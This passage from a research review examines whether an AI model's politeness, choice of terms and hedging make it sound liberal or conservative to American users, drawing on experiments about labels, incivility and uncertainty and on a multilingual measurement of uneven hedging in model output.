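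It is less clear what clue listeners used. If they infer from a name only which groups the speaker sympathises with, "illegals" should make a speaker seem conservative and "white trash" should make a speaker seem liberal. Averaged over three groups of each kind, these guesses should roughly cancel out if they are equally strong, but the average leaned conservative. Harsh names for immigrants or LGBTQ people may be stronger clues than harsh names for Christians. Alternatively, Americans may associate harsh speech in general with conservatives, in which case a polite assistant might sound slightly liberal no matter which group it was discussing.

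In the last experiment, researchers paired 972 people who disagreed about federal funding for historically Black churches and had them debate by text for 15 minutes. In each pair, they told one person to be politically correct or politically incorrect and gave the other no such instruction. Partners of politically correct speakers thought they had changed the speaker's mind more than partners of politically incorrect speakers did, although the politically correct speakers did not report being significantly more persuaded. Partners of politically correct speakers also reported being more persuaded themselves.

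Partners also thought that politically correct speakers had a more liberal position on the churches, even though the researchers had assigned the instructions at random. The effect was small (0.23 in the original figures). The instructions covered both courtesy towards the partner and the names used for other people. Politically incorrect speakers were free to call their partner a "racist" or a "snowflake" and to call religious people "Bible thumpers", and either kind of rudeness could have affected the partner's guess.

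No experiment in the series varied courtesy toward the listener while keeping the names the same. Rosenblum and colleagues doubt that their results extend to politeness in general, and cite earlier research suggesting that conservatives support politeness more than liberals do. If listeners also associate politeness with conservatives, "That's a fair question" could make an assistant sound slightly conservative while "undocumented immigrants" made it sound slightly liberal.

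Naming is therefore a better-supported source of political signal than courtesy. Changing a label alone shifted guesses about unrelated policies, and "illegal" and "undocumented" were among the words that participants in Sloman's experiments most often matched to the correct party. There is little direct evidence so far that courtesy sends a political signal, but these experiments do not rule it out.

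### The data behind the experiments

Francesca Gino co-wrote the article, which raises a question about its data. A Harvard Business School investigation concluded that she committed research misconduct in four other papers, which she denies, and Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. Many Co-Authors is a project in which researchers who published with Gino disclose where their data came from. In its *Paper #20*, Michael Rosenblum and Juliana Schroeder both state that Gino was not involved in collecting data for the pilot survey or any of the six main experiments. A message that Schroeder wrote and Rosenblum approved adds that Gino did not analyse the data either.

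The two researchers located the raw data and materials for every study and audited the paper. They found that they had misreported two averages in the six-group experiment and had matched some participants' answers with the wrong partner's in the debate experiment. According to their message, neither error changed the interpretation or statistical significance of the results, and the journal had posted a correction by March 2024. The form's column on data for reproducing the results contains only "N/A", but the message links to public data and materials, so outsiders can check the calculations. An audit by the authors is weaker evidence than an independent reanalysis, and neither would show whether new participants react the same way.

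So Gino's involvement is a weak reason to discount the results. The finding that harsh names make a speaker seem colder but harder to influence deserves fair confidence, because it recurred across several topics and held when the speaker was an acquaintance instead of a politician. Differences between liberals and conservatives are less certain, because they did not appear consistently and participants' own ideology made no detectable difference in the debates. The article's 2019 online version also gives identical averages for some ideological groups in the first two experiments, apparently because of a copying error.

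The guesses about politics deserve the least weight because they were secondary measures and the effects were small when the content stayed the same. Many of the harsh labels were also insults that no mainstream assistant would use by default. A much more realistic choice for an assistant is between "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal immigrants", which could affect guesses about party even less.

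### Partisan and neutral descriptions of an event

The experiments on labels compared respectful names with harsh ones, but an assistant may try to avoid both sides' language. *Partisan language in a polarized world* (Walker, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) tested this option in two experiments with 1,121 American Democrats and Republicans. For one change in voting rules, the liberal description was "expand voting rights", the conservative one was "reduce election security" and the neutral one was "expand mail-in voting".

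In the first experiment, participants read such descriptions as public statements by invented people. They also read a detailed account of each event, which the researchers told them to treat as accurate. They then rated how trustworthy, moral and open-minded the speaker was, and guessed the speaker's party. Speakers who used the language of a participant's own side earned the most trust. Neutral speakers earned less, and speakers who used the other side's language earned far less than neutral ones.

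Participants do not seem to have treated neutral wording as the other side's, since they trusted neutral speakers more than opponents. Trust ratings alone do not show which party they had in mind, however, because a Republican might give the same middling rating to an independent and a moderate Democrat. *More biased = more trustworthy?* (Dolan, 2025) reports that participants rated a speaker more positively the more strongly they believed the speaker belonged to their own party.

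Alexander Walker, the lead researcher, said neutral wording was the best way to earn trust from both Democrats and Republicans. This is the most encouraging result for a neutral style, because an assistant has to serve both. But a user who is used to partisan news may still trust a neutral assistant less than a familiar commentator because it doesn't use their own side's language, even if they don't hear the other side's language in it.

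Two features of the experiment may limit how well the result applies to AI. Participants could check the neutral description against a factual account, while people often ask an assistant about an event because they do not know the facts. The speakers were also strangers with no known politics, whereas many users already have opinions about AI companies. Walker considers it an open question how knowing a speaker's leanings changes the effect of partisan language.

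The three descriptions also differ in what they claim. "Expand mail-in voting" names a measure, while "expand voting rights" and "reduce election security" describe its supposed effects. Participants may therefore have trusted their own side more partly because they agreed with its claim. They may still have considered the opposing term truthful. *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* (Walker, 2023) tested agreeable and disagreeable names for the same act and found that people considered both largely truthful.

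Word choice also affected opinions of the events themselves. In the second experiment on partisan language, Democrats and Republicans moved further apart when each group read its own side's description. Extra detail about the event reduced this effect but did not remove it. *Controlling the narrative* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2021), an earlier project with 1,906 US residents, found that people judged an action more favourably when its description used a term such as "enhanced interrogation" instead of "torture". An assistant's terms can therefore influence what users think of an issue even if those users never wonder about the assistant's politics.

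### Choosing a term

Some subjects force an assistant to choose between words that already have political associations. The table gives three examples.

| Subject | Common terms | What each term emphasises |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants without legal permission to be in the United States | "Undocumented immigrants" or "illegal immigrants" | The first emphasises missing papers, the second a breach of the law |
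| People who oppose legal abortion | "Pro-life" or "anti-abortion" | The first is the movement's own name and presents its aim as protecting life; the second names what it opposes |
| The events at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 | "Protest", "riot" or "insurrection" | "Protest" emphasises political expression, "riot" violence, and "insurrection" an attack on the government |

Different names for the same person or event emphasise different things. Dolan notes that many Republicans call the events of 6 January a "protest", while many Democrats prefer "insurrection" or "riot". An assistant that uses any of these words has made a choice that some users will notice, even if it chose the word because most newspapers use it.

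Developers have written rules on terminology, but no simple rule works for every case. For example, an assistant could call groups what they call themselves. It would then say both "pro-life" and "pro-choice", which treats the two movements alike, although each side may dislike hearing the other's preferred name. The rule is less helpful for immigrants, who have no single organisation to choose a name for them, and it doesn't determine what to call an event.

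An assistant can also describe concrete actions, as Walker's neutral version did for voting. For 6 January, it could write that a crowd of Donald Trump's supporters broke into the Capitol while Congress was meeting to certify the presidential election. This is accurate and avoids all three labels, but it leaves open whether the crowd was trying to overturn the election, which is a large part of what the labels are about. A user who thinks the answer is obvious could hear the description as evasion, or as help for the other side.

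An assistant could also avoid terms that audiences associate with one party, but those associations may not match actual use. Outside the Beltway's *Speaking of Messaging…* quotes an analysis that searched newsletters from members of Congress for terms the think tank Third Way had attributed to Democrats. Many hardly appeared, and when they did, Republicans were often using them to mock Democrats or as proof of "wokeness". Voters could therefore learn mainly from Republicans to associate a word with Democrats, and an assistant that used it would sound partisan to them even if few Democratic politicians used it.

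## Civility and incivility experiments

An assistant is polite even when it isn't naming a group or describing an event, so its tone needs to be tested separately. Researchers have mostly studied incivility, which includes insults, ridicule, name-calling and other disrespect, but not disagreement itself. Most of their experiments measure how audiences respond, such as whether they trust a rude politician or want to hear more from one. A few also recorded which political side audiences thought the speaker was on, usually to check that the polite and rude versions had the same political content.

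### A polite debate and a rude one

*The New Videomalaise* (Mutz and Reeves, 2005) contains the nearest thing to a direct test of whether courtesy signals a political party. Mutz and Reeves hired actors to play two rival congressional candidates, Bob Lindzey and Neil Scott, on a mock television talk show. The actors recorded each discussion twice from the same script, with the same positions and arguments. In the civil version, they waited their turn and added phrases such as "I'm really glad Bob raised the issue", which is close to an assistant's "That's a fair question". In the uncivil version, they raised their voices, rolled their eyes and made remarks such as "You're really missing the point here Neil".

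Viewers of the uncivil version found the candidates much ruder, more hostile and more agitated. But the two groups of viewers did not differ significantly in how liberal or conservative, or how Democratic or Republican, they thought the candidates were.

This is weak evidence that courtesy has no political meaning. Only 120 people watched the debates. With groups of about 60, researchers have nearly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, but only about a 20% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth, which is closer to what Sloman and colleagues found for single synonyms. The candidates' positions on matters such as free trade and tobacco regulation also gave viewers better clues to their politics than their manners did.

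Another limitation of the design is that the candidates were either both polite or both rude. Viewers would normally expect rivals for one seat to come from different parties, so someone who associated rudeness with Republicans could hardly conclude that both men were Republicans. A debate between one polite and one rude candidate would have been more revealing. The experiment also predates Donald Trump's political career, which may have changed what Americans associate with insults.

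In a check before the larger experiment in *How Incivility on Partisan Media (De-)Polarizes the Electorate*, Druckman, Gubitz and colleagues (2017) gave 88 students a civil or uncivil commentary on oil pipelines, attributed to either the conservative Fox News or the liberal MSNBC. On a five-point scale from Democratic to Republican, students rated the slant of the MSNBC text at 1.40 when it was civil and 1.32 when it was uncivil. The figures for Fox were 4.41 and 4.53. Neither difference was statistically significant, but tone could have had little effect on the ratings because students saw the channel's name.

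### Rudeness as a sign of commitment

In that small sample, rudeness moved each channel's rating slightly further towards its own side. This could easily be chance, but it is also consistent with audiences taking rudeness as a sign of how committed a speaker is rather than which party the speaker supports.

*Mehmet Oz's provocative rhetoric served as a costly signal, new study suggests* (Dolan, 2025) describes three experiments by Sosuke Okada and Nicholas Buttrick on whether provocative rhetoric works as a costly signal. More than 1,700 American conservatives read social media posts by invented Republican candidates. In the third experiment, both versions of the post strongly opposed gun control, but one used inflammatory language. Participants thought the inflammatory candidate was less willing to compromise with Democrats. They also trusted him less and were less inclined to vote for him.

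Inflammatory candidates fared better in the two earlier experiments. Conservatives who strongly disliked Democrats tended to trust these candidates more, because they seemed unlikely to make deals with the other side. However, the posts differed in content as well as tone. The civil ones often offered "thoughts and prayers" after a mass shooting, while the inflammatory ones promoted guns.

In the third experiment, participants already knew the candidate's party, and they inferred from his tone alone how committed he was to it. If Democrats respond in the same way, which Okada and Buttrick did not test, insults make a speaker from either party sound like a hardliner, and courtesy makes the speaker sound like a moderate. A blunt assistant such as xAI's Grok might then seem more partisan than a polite one, even to users who could not tell from its bluntness which side it was on.

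### What rudeness costs a speaker

The talk-show experiments were designed mainly to measure trust in politics. In the first, with 67 participants, people who watched the uncivil debate came away with less trust in politicians, Congress and the American system of government. The second experiment added a group who watched a basketball video instead. On a combined index, average trust was 0.19 after the civil debate, 0.08 after the basketball and −0.25 after the uncivil debate. Only the uncivil group differed significantly from the basketball group.

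Rudeness lowered trust, but there was no clear evidence that politeness raised it. Mutz and Reeves's explanation is that people expect courtesy in ordinary conversation and react when someone is rude. Users may likewise notice an assistant's courtesy only when it goes well beyond ordinary manners.

The groups no longer differed in trust when interviewers telephoned about a month later. The initial loss of trust was greatest among people who avoid conflict, while those who enjoy disagreement had slightly more trust after the uncivil debate. As the politics site Good Authority points out, people outside a laboratory choose what to watch, and those who choose angry television may be the ones it affects least.

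*The Montagu Principle* (Frimer and Skitka, 2018) reports two observational studies and four experiments, with 4,837 participants in total, on whether politicians' own supporters like them to be rude to opponents. Civility sometimes improved a politician's reputation and sometimes made no difference, but it never harmed it. Rude remarks made the speaker seem less warm and had less effect on how honest or dominant the speaker seemed.

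Jeremy Frimer described experiments on civility in an interview with Krebs, *Why Kindness Is a Winning Campaign Tactic*. In one, participants read either civil tweets by Trump or several of his most insulting ones. Opponents, undecided people and ordinary supporters all approved of him less after reading the insults, while diehard supporters did not change their opinion. In another experiment, even diehard supporters thought better of Trump when he answered a personal attack politely.

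One of the observational studies measured civility by features of speech that closely resemble the assistant voice. The researchers searched more than 200 million words spoken in Congress since the mid-1990s for titles such as "Congresswoman", tentative phrases such as "I suggest" and impersonal wording in place of "I" and "you". The public tended to approve of Congress more when its members spoke this way, even after the researchers controlled for political polarisation and the state of the economy. The measure combines courtesy with hedging, so the study cannot show which of them mattered. It also cannot show whether people associate the style with one party, because it looked at approval of Congress as a whole.

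People also prefer not to listen to rude politicians. Feinberg and Frimer (2022), in *Incivility Diminishes Interest in What Politicians Have to Say*, compared how many new Twitter followers Trump and Joe Biden gained after civil and uncivil days. Their model implies that Trump gained about 43,000 after a very civil day and 16,000 after a very uncivil one, while Biden gained about 45,000 and 11,000. Bad news could have caused both the rudeness and the slower growth, so they also ran experiments.

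In one of these, 1,479 Democrats and Republicans each read tweets by five real politicians from one party. Half saw the original, uncivil tweets, and half saw versions without the insults. After each tweet, participants chose whether to hear more from that politician or from someone else in the same party. They chose the politician 1.89 times out of five on average when the tweets were civil and 1.59 times when they were not. This small effect did not differ significantly according to whether the politician belonged to the participant's own party. (The printed figures for that comparison are inconsistent, since an F of 2.93 implies a p-value of about .09 and not .207, but neither is significant.)

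Politicians may still have reasons to be rude. *If we don't like polarizing politicians, why do we get them?* (Grossmann, 2025) introduces research by Mia Costa of Dartmouth College, who finds that divisive rhetoric brings donations, viral posts and cable news appearances even though most Americans neither like nor reward it. An assistant's developer has less to gain from rudeness, because the assistant already has the attention of a user who has just asked it a question.

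### Rudeness from one's own side

The larger experiment by Druckman and colleagues tested how people respond to incivility when they already know the speaker's side. In March 2017 they gave 5,031 Americans a commentary on the Keystone XL and Dakota Access oil pipelines. The MSNBC version opposed the pipelines and the Fox version supported them. In the uncivil versions, the host insulted the other side and looked outraged in a photograph. The table shows how the uncivil version changed the average answers of Democrats and Republicans, compared with the civil version from the same channel. Each number is a percentage of the full scale.

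| What participants rated | Uncivil commentary from their own party's channel | Uncivil commentary from the other party's channel |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards their own party | −3 | +3 |
| Warmth towards the other party | +4 | −5 |
| Trust in their own party | −4 | +4 |
| Trust in the other party | +2 | −4 |
| Agreement with their own party on the pipelines | −5 | +4 |

Rudeness hurt the standing of whichever party the channel represented. The gap in warmth between the two parties was 7 points smaller when commentary from participants' own side was rude rather than civil, and 8 points larger when the rude commentary came from the other side. The experiment had no group without commentary, so the results cannot separate the harm done by rudeness from the benefit of civility.

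If people judge assistants similarly, a user who already thinks an assistant speaks for one side may credit or blame that side for the assistant's manners. The manners would then have political consequences even though the user did not infer the assistant's side from them.

Walter and Kutlaca (2023), in *Tolerance of political intolerance*, asked Americans about a politician from their own party who called someone a "lunatic" on Twitter. Respondents disapproved on average, but less so when the target was an opponent. On a scale from −100 to +100, average approval was −18 when the target belonged to the other party and −45 when the target was a party colleague.

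In the same experiment, Democrats disapproved somewhat more than Republicans did (−36 against −27), but this is weak evidence of a general party difference in dislike of rudeness. The researchers had excluded 545 of the original 1,024 participants, many of whom had misunderstood who was insulting whom, and a second experiment with 296 participants found no significant difference between the parties.

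### Who hears incivility

People who agree that civility is a virtue can still disagree about whether a particular remark is civil. Participants rated the pipeline commentaries for incivility on a five-point scale, and each group's average can be calculated from the published coefficients. Democrats found the civil Fox commentary about as uncivil (3.09) as Republicans found the insulting one (3.08). Party made less difference for MSNBC, where Republicans rated the civil commentary at 2.81, below the 3.29 that Democrats gave the insulting one.

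A text with no insults can seem rude to readers who distrust its source. A conservative who regards an assistant as liberal might hear condescension in a sentence that a liberal finds courteous. Making the sentence more polite may not change the conservative's mind, because much of the impression comes from the company's name.

Vargiu, Nai and Garzia (2025), in *Incivility Does Not Exist*, argue that incivility is always a perception rather than a fixed property of words. In February 2024 they showed 1,884 Americans tweets by invented candidates. Each candidate's final tweet contained either an insult, such as "Idiots, the lot of them!", or sarcastic ridicule. The researchers varied the candidate's sex, party, character and background, and the circumstances of the attack. Participants then rated the final tweet's incivility from 0 to 100.

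Participants rated an attack by a candidate from their own party 2.7 points less uncivil than one by a candidate whose party was unknown, and an attack by a candidate from the other party 3.9 points more uncivil. The candidate's sex made no clear difference. The researchers had expected people to tolerate insults more from candidates who valued strength over kindness, and in elections where insults were common. Participants instead saw more incivility in both cases. The results supported none of the preregistered hypotheses, so the evidence that perceptions vary is stronger than the evidence for any explanation of how they vary.

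People with certain attitudes also saw less incivility in these attacks. The link was clearest for authoritarian aggression, the belief that harming others is justified when an authority approves of it or needs protection. Each additional point on a seven-point scale went with an incivility rating 1.86 points lower, or about 11 points from one end of the scale to the other. For populist attitudes that difference was only about 4 points, and the link appeared for ridicule but not for direct insults. These are correlations after controlling for party identification.

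People who see little incivility in an insult may also see little difference between a polite assistant and a blunt one. Perceptions could also differ outside the United States, since cultures that value directness may tolerate impoliteness more, as Vargiu and colleagues note.

Aspects of a speaker's identity other than party can also affect how people judge incivility. Vargiu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that Americans tend to penalise uncivil language less from Black men than from White men. An assistant has no race, but if a developer gives it a human voice or face, people can judge that as well as its words.

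It is almost impossible to separate a famous politician's style from everything else voters know about them. *Democrats rejected Trump's speaking style more than Republicans rejected Harris's* (Dolan, 2026) reports a survey in which Lluc Vila-Boix and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults in October 2024 how acceptable they found each candidate's way of communicating. Among Democrats, 69% found Donald Trump's style completely unacceptable, while 41% of Republicans said the same of Kamala Harris's. Republicans were also less likely to accept Trump's style (72%) than Democrats were to accept Harris's (86%).

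These figures are consistent with a shared dislike of rudeness, since Trump is much better known for insults than Harris. Yet 41% of Republicans completely rejected Harris's style. They may have disliked something else about how she speaks, or found it hard to judge the style of someone they opposed. The survey measured how respondents received each candidate's style, not whether they would infer a speaker's politics from it.

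### Two predictions about a polite stranger

One prediction is that when a polite stranger says nothing to reveal a party, Americans will guess it by association. Trump's insults are so well known that The New York Times kept a list of those he posted on Twitter, and Americans may have come to link rudeness with Republican leaders and civility with Democratic ones. If so, listeners from both parties should tend to guess that the stranger is a Democrat.

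The other prediction relies on projection, the tendency to attribute one's own views to people one admires. The political scientists Stuart Turnbull-Dugarte and Markus Wagner found that people tended to guess that fictional heroes were on their own political side and villains on the other. If Americans admire civility, Democrats and Republicans should each guess that the polite stranger belongs to their own party.

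| How listeners guess | Democrats' guess about a polite stranger | Republicans' guess about a polite stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Association with Democratic leaders | More likely a Democrat | More likely a Democrat |
| Projection | More likely a Democrat | More likely a Republican |

The evidence leans slightly towards projection. Both parties generally prefer civil politicians, which projection requires. The talk-show experiment also found no overall effect on perceived party, which is weak evidence against association. This result is not evidence against projection, because Mutz and Reeves compared averages across all viewers, so opposite shifts among Democrats and Republicans would have cancelled out.

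There is also some evidence that people associate politeness with a political side. In Rosenblum and colleagues' debates, politically correct partners seemed slightly more liberal, though this may have been because of the terms they used for groups rather than their courtesy. The experiments on Southern accents give another reason for caution. Republicans thought less of the speaker for having the accent but still assigned the speaker to their own party, so a strong stereotype can evidently outweigh listeners' wish to claim only admirable people for their own side.

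Both processes could also operate together. If association made every listener 10 percentage points more likely to guess "Democrat", and projection added 10 points among Democrats and subtracted 10 among Republicans, Democrats would become 20 points more likely to guess "Democrat" and Republicans' guesses would not change. A researcher who tested only Republicans would wrongly conclude that they do not associate courtesy with a party.

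Researchers could test this directly by varying only a stranger's courtesy, asking listeners to guess the stranger's party, and reporting Democrats' and Republicans' guesses separately. The talk-show experiment came close, but it did not report the two groups' guesses separately, and its two candidates always behaved alike. To test an assistant, researchers would also need to ask whether each listener liked the courtesy. If listeners project their own politics onto an assistant they like, a conservative who finds the courtesy warm should place the assistant further to the right than a conservative who finds it patronising, and liberals should show the reverse pattern. If that happens, some people who complain that polite AI sounds liberal may be irritated by its manner first and guess its politics afterwards.

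### Whether civility protects those in charge

Critics of civility norms object that courtesy is not neutral even if it belongs to no party. Vargiu and colleagues summarise the argument that civility is usually the preferred language of political elites, who can dismiss minority views by calling the people who express them uncivil. A group with little power may need to be rude to get attention, in which case demanding politeness favours people who are content with the status quo. On this view, the assistant voice suggests support for the establishment.

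Their own data offer modest support. Participants who felt socially marginalised saw less incivility in the candidates' attacks, but the difference between the two ends of an 11-point scale was only about 4.5 points out of 100. Feeling marginalised is also different from belonging to a group with little power, and a correlation cannot show that exclusion changes how people hear an insult.

The usual reply is that rudeness hurts those who use it, whatever their party. Feinberg and Frimer support this for politicians with their experiments, and they cite other research in which observers felt more distant from uncivil protesters and supported them less. If rudeness also reduces support for outsiders, advising them to be civil may help them.

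But this reply addresses whether rudeness works, while the objection is partly about who decides what counts as rude. People judged the same words in the pipeline commentaries as less civil when they came from the other side, which makes this a practical concern. Most of the experiments also tested politicians, who already have an audience. For a group that nobody listens to, attention may be worth some loss of approval.

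An assistant can be courteous without requiring courtesy from others. When summarising an angry speech by striking workers, it can report their accusations and anger in an even tone. If it instead treats the anger as a reason to doubt the workers' claims, or softens "they lied to us" into "communication could have been better", it gives the employer an advantage, regardless of how politely it addresses the user.

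## Hedging and expressed uncertainty

Assistants can soften both their own claims and other people's with hedges such as "may", "probably" and "some evidence suggests". Listeners might hear this as political because they associate hedging in general with one party, or because they notice that a speaker hedges one side's arguments more than the other's. Researchers have barely tested whether Americans associate hedging in general with a party, but several teams have measured uneven hedging, or something close to it, in AI output.

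### Why speakers hedge

Speakers use the same words for different purposes, and listeners have to guess which purpose applies.

| Purpose of the hedge | Example | When the speaker would drop it |
|---|---|---|
| To report real uncertainty | "The new law will probably raise rents" | When the evidence improves |
| To avoid commitment | "There may be merit in both views", from someone who favours one | When taking a side is no longer risky |
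| To be courteous | "You might want to check that total", from someone who has seen the mistake | When nobody's feelings are at stake |

Hedges that report uncertainty can be fairly precise. *How Hedges Impact Persuasion*, by Oba and Berger, cites work on language at the CIA in which "almost certainly" means a probability of about 90% and "likely" about 75%. Other hedges protect the speaker. Jonah Berger, a marketing professor at the Wharton School, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Hedging Make You a Better Communicator?* that some people hedge because they "want to avoid being attacked for being wrong".

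Courtesy and self-protection often go together. Gotzner (2026), in *Does It Matter What Is Said and Who Said It?*, gives the example of saying "Your shirt is not pretty" instead of "The shirt is ugly", which spares the listener's feelings and lets the speaker deny having meant anything worse.

A user who reads "There are reasonable arguments on each side" may take it as honest doubt, which gives them little reason to think about the assistant's politics. They may instead take it as a dodge and suspect that the assistant is hiding a view. If they already distrust its developer, they may feel able to guess what that view is.

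### What hedges do to a speaker's standing

Early research linked hedging to low status. The anthropologist William O'Barr examined more than 150 hours of courtroom testimony and found that defendants and ordinary witnesses hedged more than judges and expert witnesses. This complicates the idea that hedging sounds educated and therefore, to some Americans, Democratic.

In 2005, Kevin Blankenship and Thomas Holtgraves found that hedges made a message less persuasive. A 2011 study by Hosman and Siltanen found no effect. Oba and Berger think such results conflict because researchers have treated all hedges as alike. Blankenship and Holtgraves, for example, compared a message containing six different hedges with one containing none.

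Oba and Berger varied how likely a hedge makes a claim sound and whether the speaker takes personal responsibility for the claim. In one experiment, 111 people chose between two articles, one of which would take longer to read for the same pay. A comment, supposedly from an earlier participant, recommended the longer one. It persuaded 63% of readers whether it said "This will be a great article" or began with "I believe", but only 20% when it began with "I guess".

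In a second experiment of the same size, 68% followed the unhedged recommendation, 63% followed one that began "Looks to me like" and 44% followed one that began "Looks like". The difference between the two hedged versions could be due to chance (p = .10). But in an experiment with 400 people, personal hedges were clearly more persuasive, scoring 4.86 out of 7 compared with 4.38 for impersonal ones. In both experiments, the more persuasive hedges also made the speaker seem more confident.

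Assistants often use the hedges that did worst in these experiments. "Research suggests that a large increase may cost jobs" is impersonal, and "may" suggests a fairly low probability. But adding "I think" might not help an assistant as much as it helps a person. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the published version of the research found that personal hedges had less of an advantage when the speaker was a brand. An assistant is a company's product that talks like a person, so people could respond to its hedges as they would to a brand's or as they would to a person's.

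The effect of hedging should also depend on how knowledgeable users think the assistant is. When a trusted mechanic recommended a used car, "almost certainly" was more persuasive than "it feels like" (4.88 against 4.53 out of 7). The wording made no difference when the speaker knew little about cars. These experiments concerned shopping and reading, though, so they are not evidence that sounding unsure makes a speaker seem like a Democrat.

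### Politicians who admit uncertainty

In *The Political Consequences of Communicating Uncertainty*, Tingley and Tomz (2014) tested how Americans respond when politicians hedge about climate change. In one experiment, 1,499 adults read a speech by an unnamed Democratic congressman who wanted limits on fossil fuels. In some versions he was completely certain that global warming would flood coastal cities and that new laws would delay it. In others he put the odds of one or both at about 80%. Participants rated the fully certain politician 54 out of 100 on average, and every other version scored within 2 points of that. Hedging made no significant difference among supporters or opponents of the laws.

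Another of their experiments asked 1,814 adults to choose between pairs of candidates with different levels of certainty that warming was happening. Participants tended to prefer candidates about as certain as they were. Those who were somewhat sure of warming chose a like-minded candidate 66% of the time, an extremely sure one 55% and one who didn't know 50%. Those who were extremely sure of warming gave somewhat sure candidates 11 percentage points less support than extremely sure ones.

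Participants may have been rewarding agreement about the evidence rather than a style of speaking. If users judge assistants the same way, someone who is certain about an issue will dislike hedges that a less certain person finds sensible, even if both belong to the same party.

Tingley and Tomz also examined an advocacy group's collection of statements by 163 members of Congress who denied or questioned climate change. Of the statements about whether warming was happening or what caused it, 58% acknowledged some uncertainty. Dave Camp, a Republican, said there "remains a great deal of uncertainty" in the evidence. The group may have picked the quotations to make sceptics look bad, but a separate analysis of tweets linked Democrats with confident statements that climate change was real.

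An American who hears a speaker say "the causes of warming are uncertain" may think the speaker sounds Republican, but may draw the opposite conclusion from "the effects of immigration on wages are uncertain". A hedge's political meaning probably depends on which claim it weakens, so a general rule that hedging sounds liberal would often be wrong.

No published experiment seems to have varied hedging alone and then asked listeners to guess the speaker's party. Tingley and Tomz told participants each candidate's party, so participants didn't have to guess it. The nearest evidence on wording is Roberts and Utych's finding that feminine language makes candidates seem more liberal, but hedges don't necessarily sound feminine. Researchers could test this by removing the party from a politician's speech and changing only its hedges. The speech would have to be on a subject where the parties have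 no known positions, because support for limits on fossil fuels, for example, would reveal the speaker's party.

### How partisans hear "likely"

Listeners' politics can also affect what they think a hedge means. "Likely" usually suggests "not certain", although a speaker can call something likely and then add that it is certain without contradiction. On 1 November 2024, four days before the presidential election, Gotzner showed 120 Democratic and Republican voters short statements attributed to Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, each containing a weak adjective such as "likely". Participants said whether they thought the politician meant, for example, "likely but not certain".

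Participants inferred an unstated meaning more often when the speaker was from their own side, by an average of 14 percentage points. Gotzner's explanation is that people are more willing to infer such meanings when they trust the speaker. The average covers 70 adjectives, many of them unrelated to uncertainty, so the result may not apply equally to every hedge.

If the same is true of assistants, an assistant that says "likely" to signal doubt might convey that doubt least well to users who think it is on the other political side. But Gotzner's participants still recognised their opponents' implied meanings 19 percentage points more often than participants in an earlier study recognised those of an unknown speaker called John or Mary. Gotzner suggests that listeners expect powerful people to choose their words deliberately. Users might expect the same of a large AI company, or they might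 treat its assistant more like an unknown speaker.

### One answer in three versions

Hedging only some of the arguments can favour one side. The table shows three invented answers to the question "Should a city adopt rent control?"

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| No hedges | "Consider two effects. Rent control helps existing tenants stay in their homes. It also reduces the supply of rental housing." |
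| Equal hedges | "You might want to consider two effects. Rent control may help existing tenants stay in their homes. It may also reduce the supply of rental housing." |
| Hedges on one side | "You might want to consider two effects. Rent control helps existing tenants stay in their homes. Some economists argue that it may also reduce the supply of rental housing." |

Replacing "Consider" with "You might want to consider" makes the advice more courteous without changing either claim about rent control.

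Adding "may" weakens both claims, as it did in the minimum-wage answer. "Some economists argue" changes the claim about supply more, because the sentence is then about what economists argue and would be true even if they were wrong. It also suggests that other economists disagree.

The version with hedges on only one side therefore implies a position. It presents the benefit to tenants as a fact and the harm to housing supply as a disputed possibility, so it sounds friendlier to rent control, which is usually a left-wing cause in the United States. Moving the hedges to the sentence about tenants would make it sound less friendly. Counting hedges without noting where they fall would not reveal this difference, because both versions have the same number.

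Uneven hedging can be fair. If the evidence for one effect is much stronger, an accurate answer should express more doubt about the other. But a reader who doesn't know the evidence can't tell from the wording alone whether the assistant is being careful or partisan.

### Measuring uneven hedging

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest measurement of hedging, covering 11 models, 14 topics and 16 languages. Each model wrote passages for and against a position, for example a news article about climate change "supporting environmental policies" and another opposing them. An AI model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, then graded how much each passage hedged. A score of 1 meant no hedging, 2 one minor caveat, 3 several caveats, and 5 so much hedging that the position was hard to find.

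The models hedged an average of 0.43 points more when arguing against a position than when arguing for it. A gap of that size would appear if, for example, every supporting passage scored 2, while 43% of the opposing passages scored 3 and the rest scored 2. The gap was in the same direction for every model and in every language. It ranged from 0.11 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.88 for Cohere's Aya Expanse 32B, and from 0.18 to 0.71 across languages, with English near the top. This is rare evidence from outside the United States, but it concerns what models write, not how people in other countries hear it.

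The scores measure more than tone, because the grading instructions counted opposing arguments as hedging, along with caveats and expressions of uncertainty. A writer who argues against a policy often has to describe the case for it first, which could raise the score even if the writer then firmly rejects that case. The prompts may also have raised the opposing side's scores. They used words such as "defending" and "promoting" for the supporting side but included "questioning" for the opposing side, which encourages more tentative writing.

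No humans checked the grades. The hedging scores correlated at 0.65 and 0.73 with those of two other AI graders, so the graders were measuring something similar, but they could share the same mistakes. Gemini 3 Flash also graded its own passages and found the smallest gap in them. Amayuelas and colleagues found no sign that it favoured itself when judging whether models helped both sides equally, but that grade was separate from the hedging score. The direction of the gap is therefore more reliable than its exact size.

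### Why "pro" does not mean "left"

Models hedged more on the "con" side, meaning the side that opposed the position the researchers had named. In American politics, supporting those positions would sound left-wing in some cases and right-wing in others.

| Positions that "pro" passages supported | Side that support usually suggests in the United States |
|---|---|
| "Environmental policies", "gender policies", "migration flows" | Left |
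| "Security measures", "defense operations", "national identity" | Right |
| "Medical services", "school systems", "urban mobility" | Neither |

Few people are against medical services as such, so a model asked to oppose them may hedge because the request is odd. Models may also generally support things more readily than they oppose them. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared models' stances after supportive or opposing wording with their stances on the original survey questions. Supportive wording shifted stances 0.74 points towards the "pro" side, while opposing wording shifted them only 0.23 points the other way. The experiment could not show whether the models' politics caused the difference.

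Politics may still explain part of the hedging gap. Gemini's ratings of whether models helped both sides equally showed the most imbalance on gender, immigration and climate change. The "pro" side usually got more help, and on those three topics the American left takes that side. But the average hedging gap combines all 14 topics, so it cannot show whether the extra hedges were also concentrated in those three.

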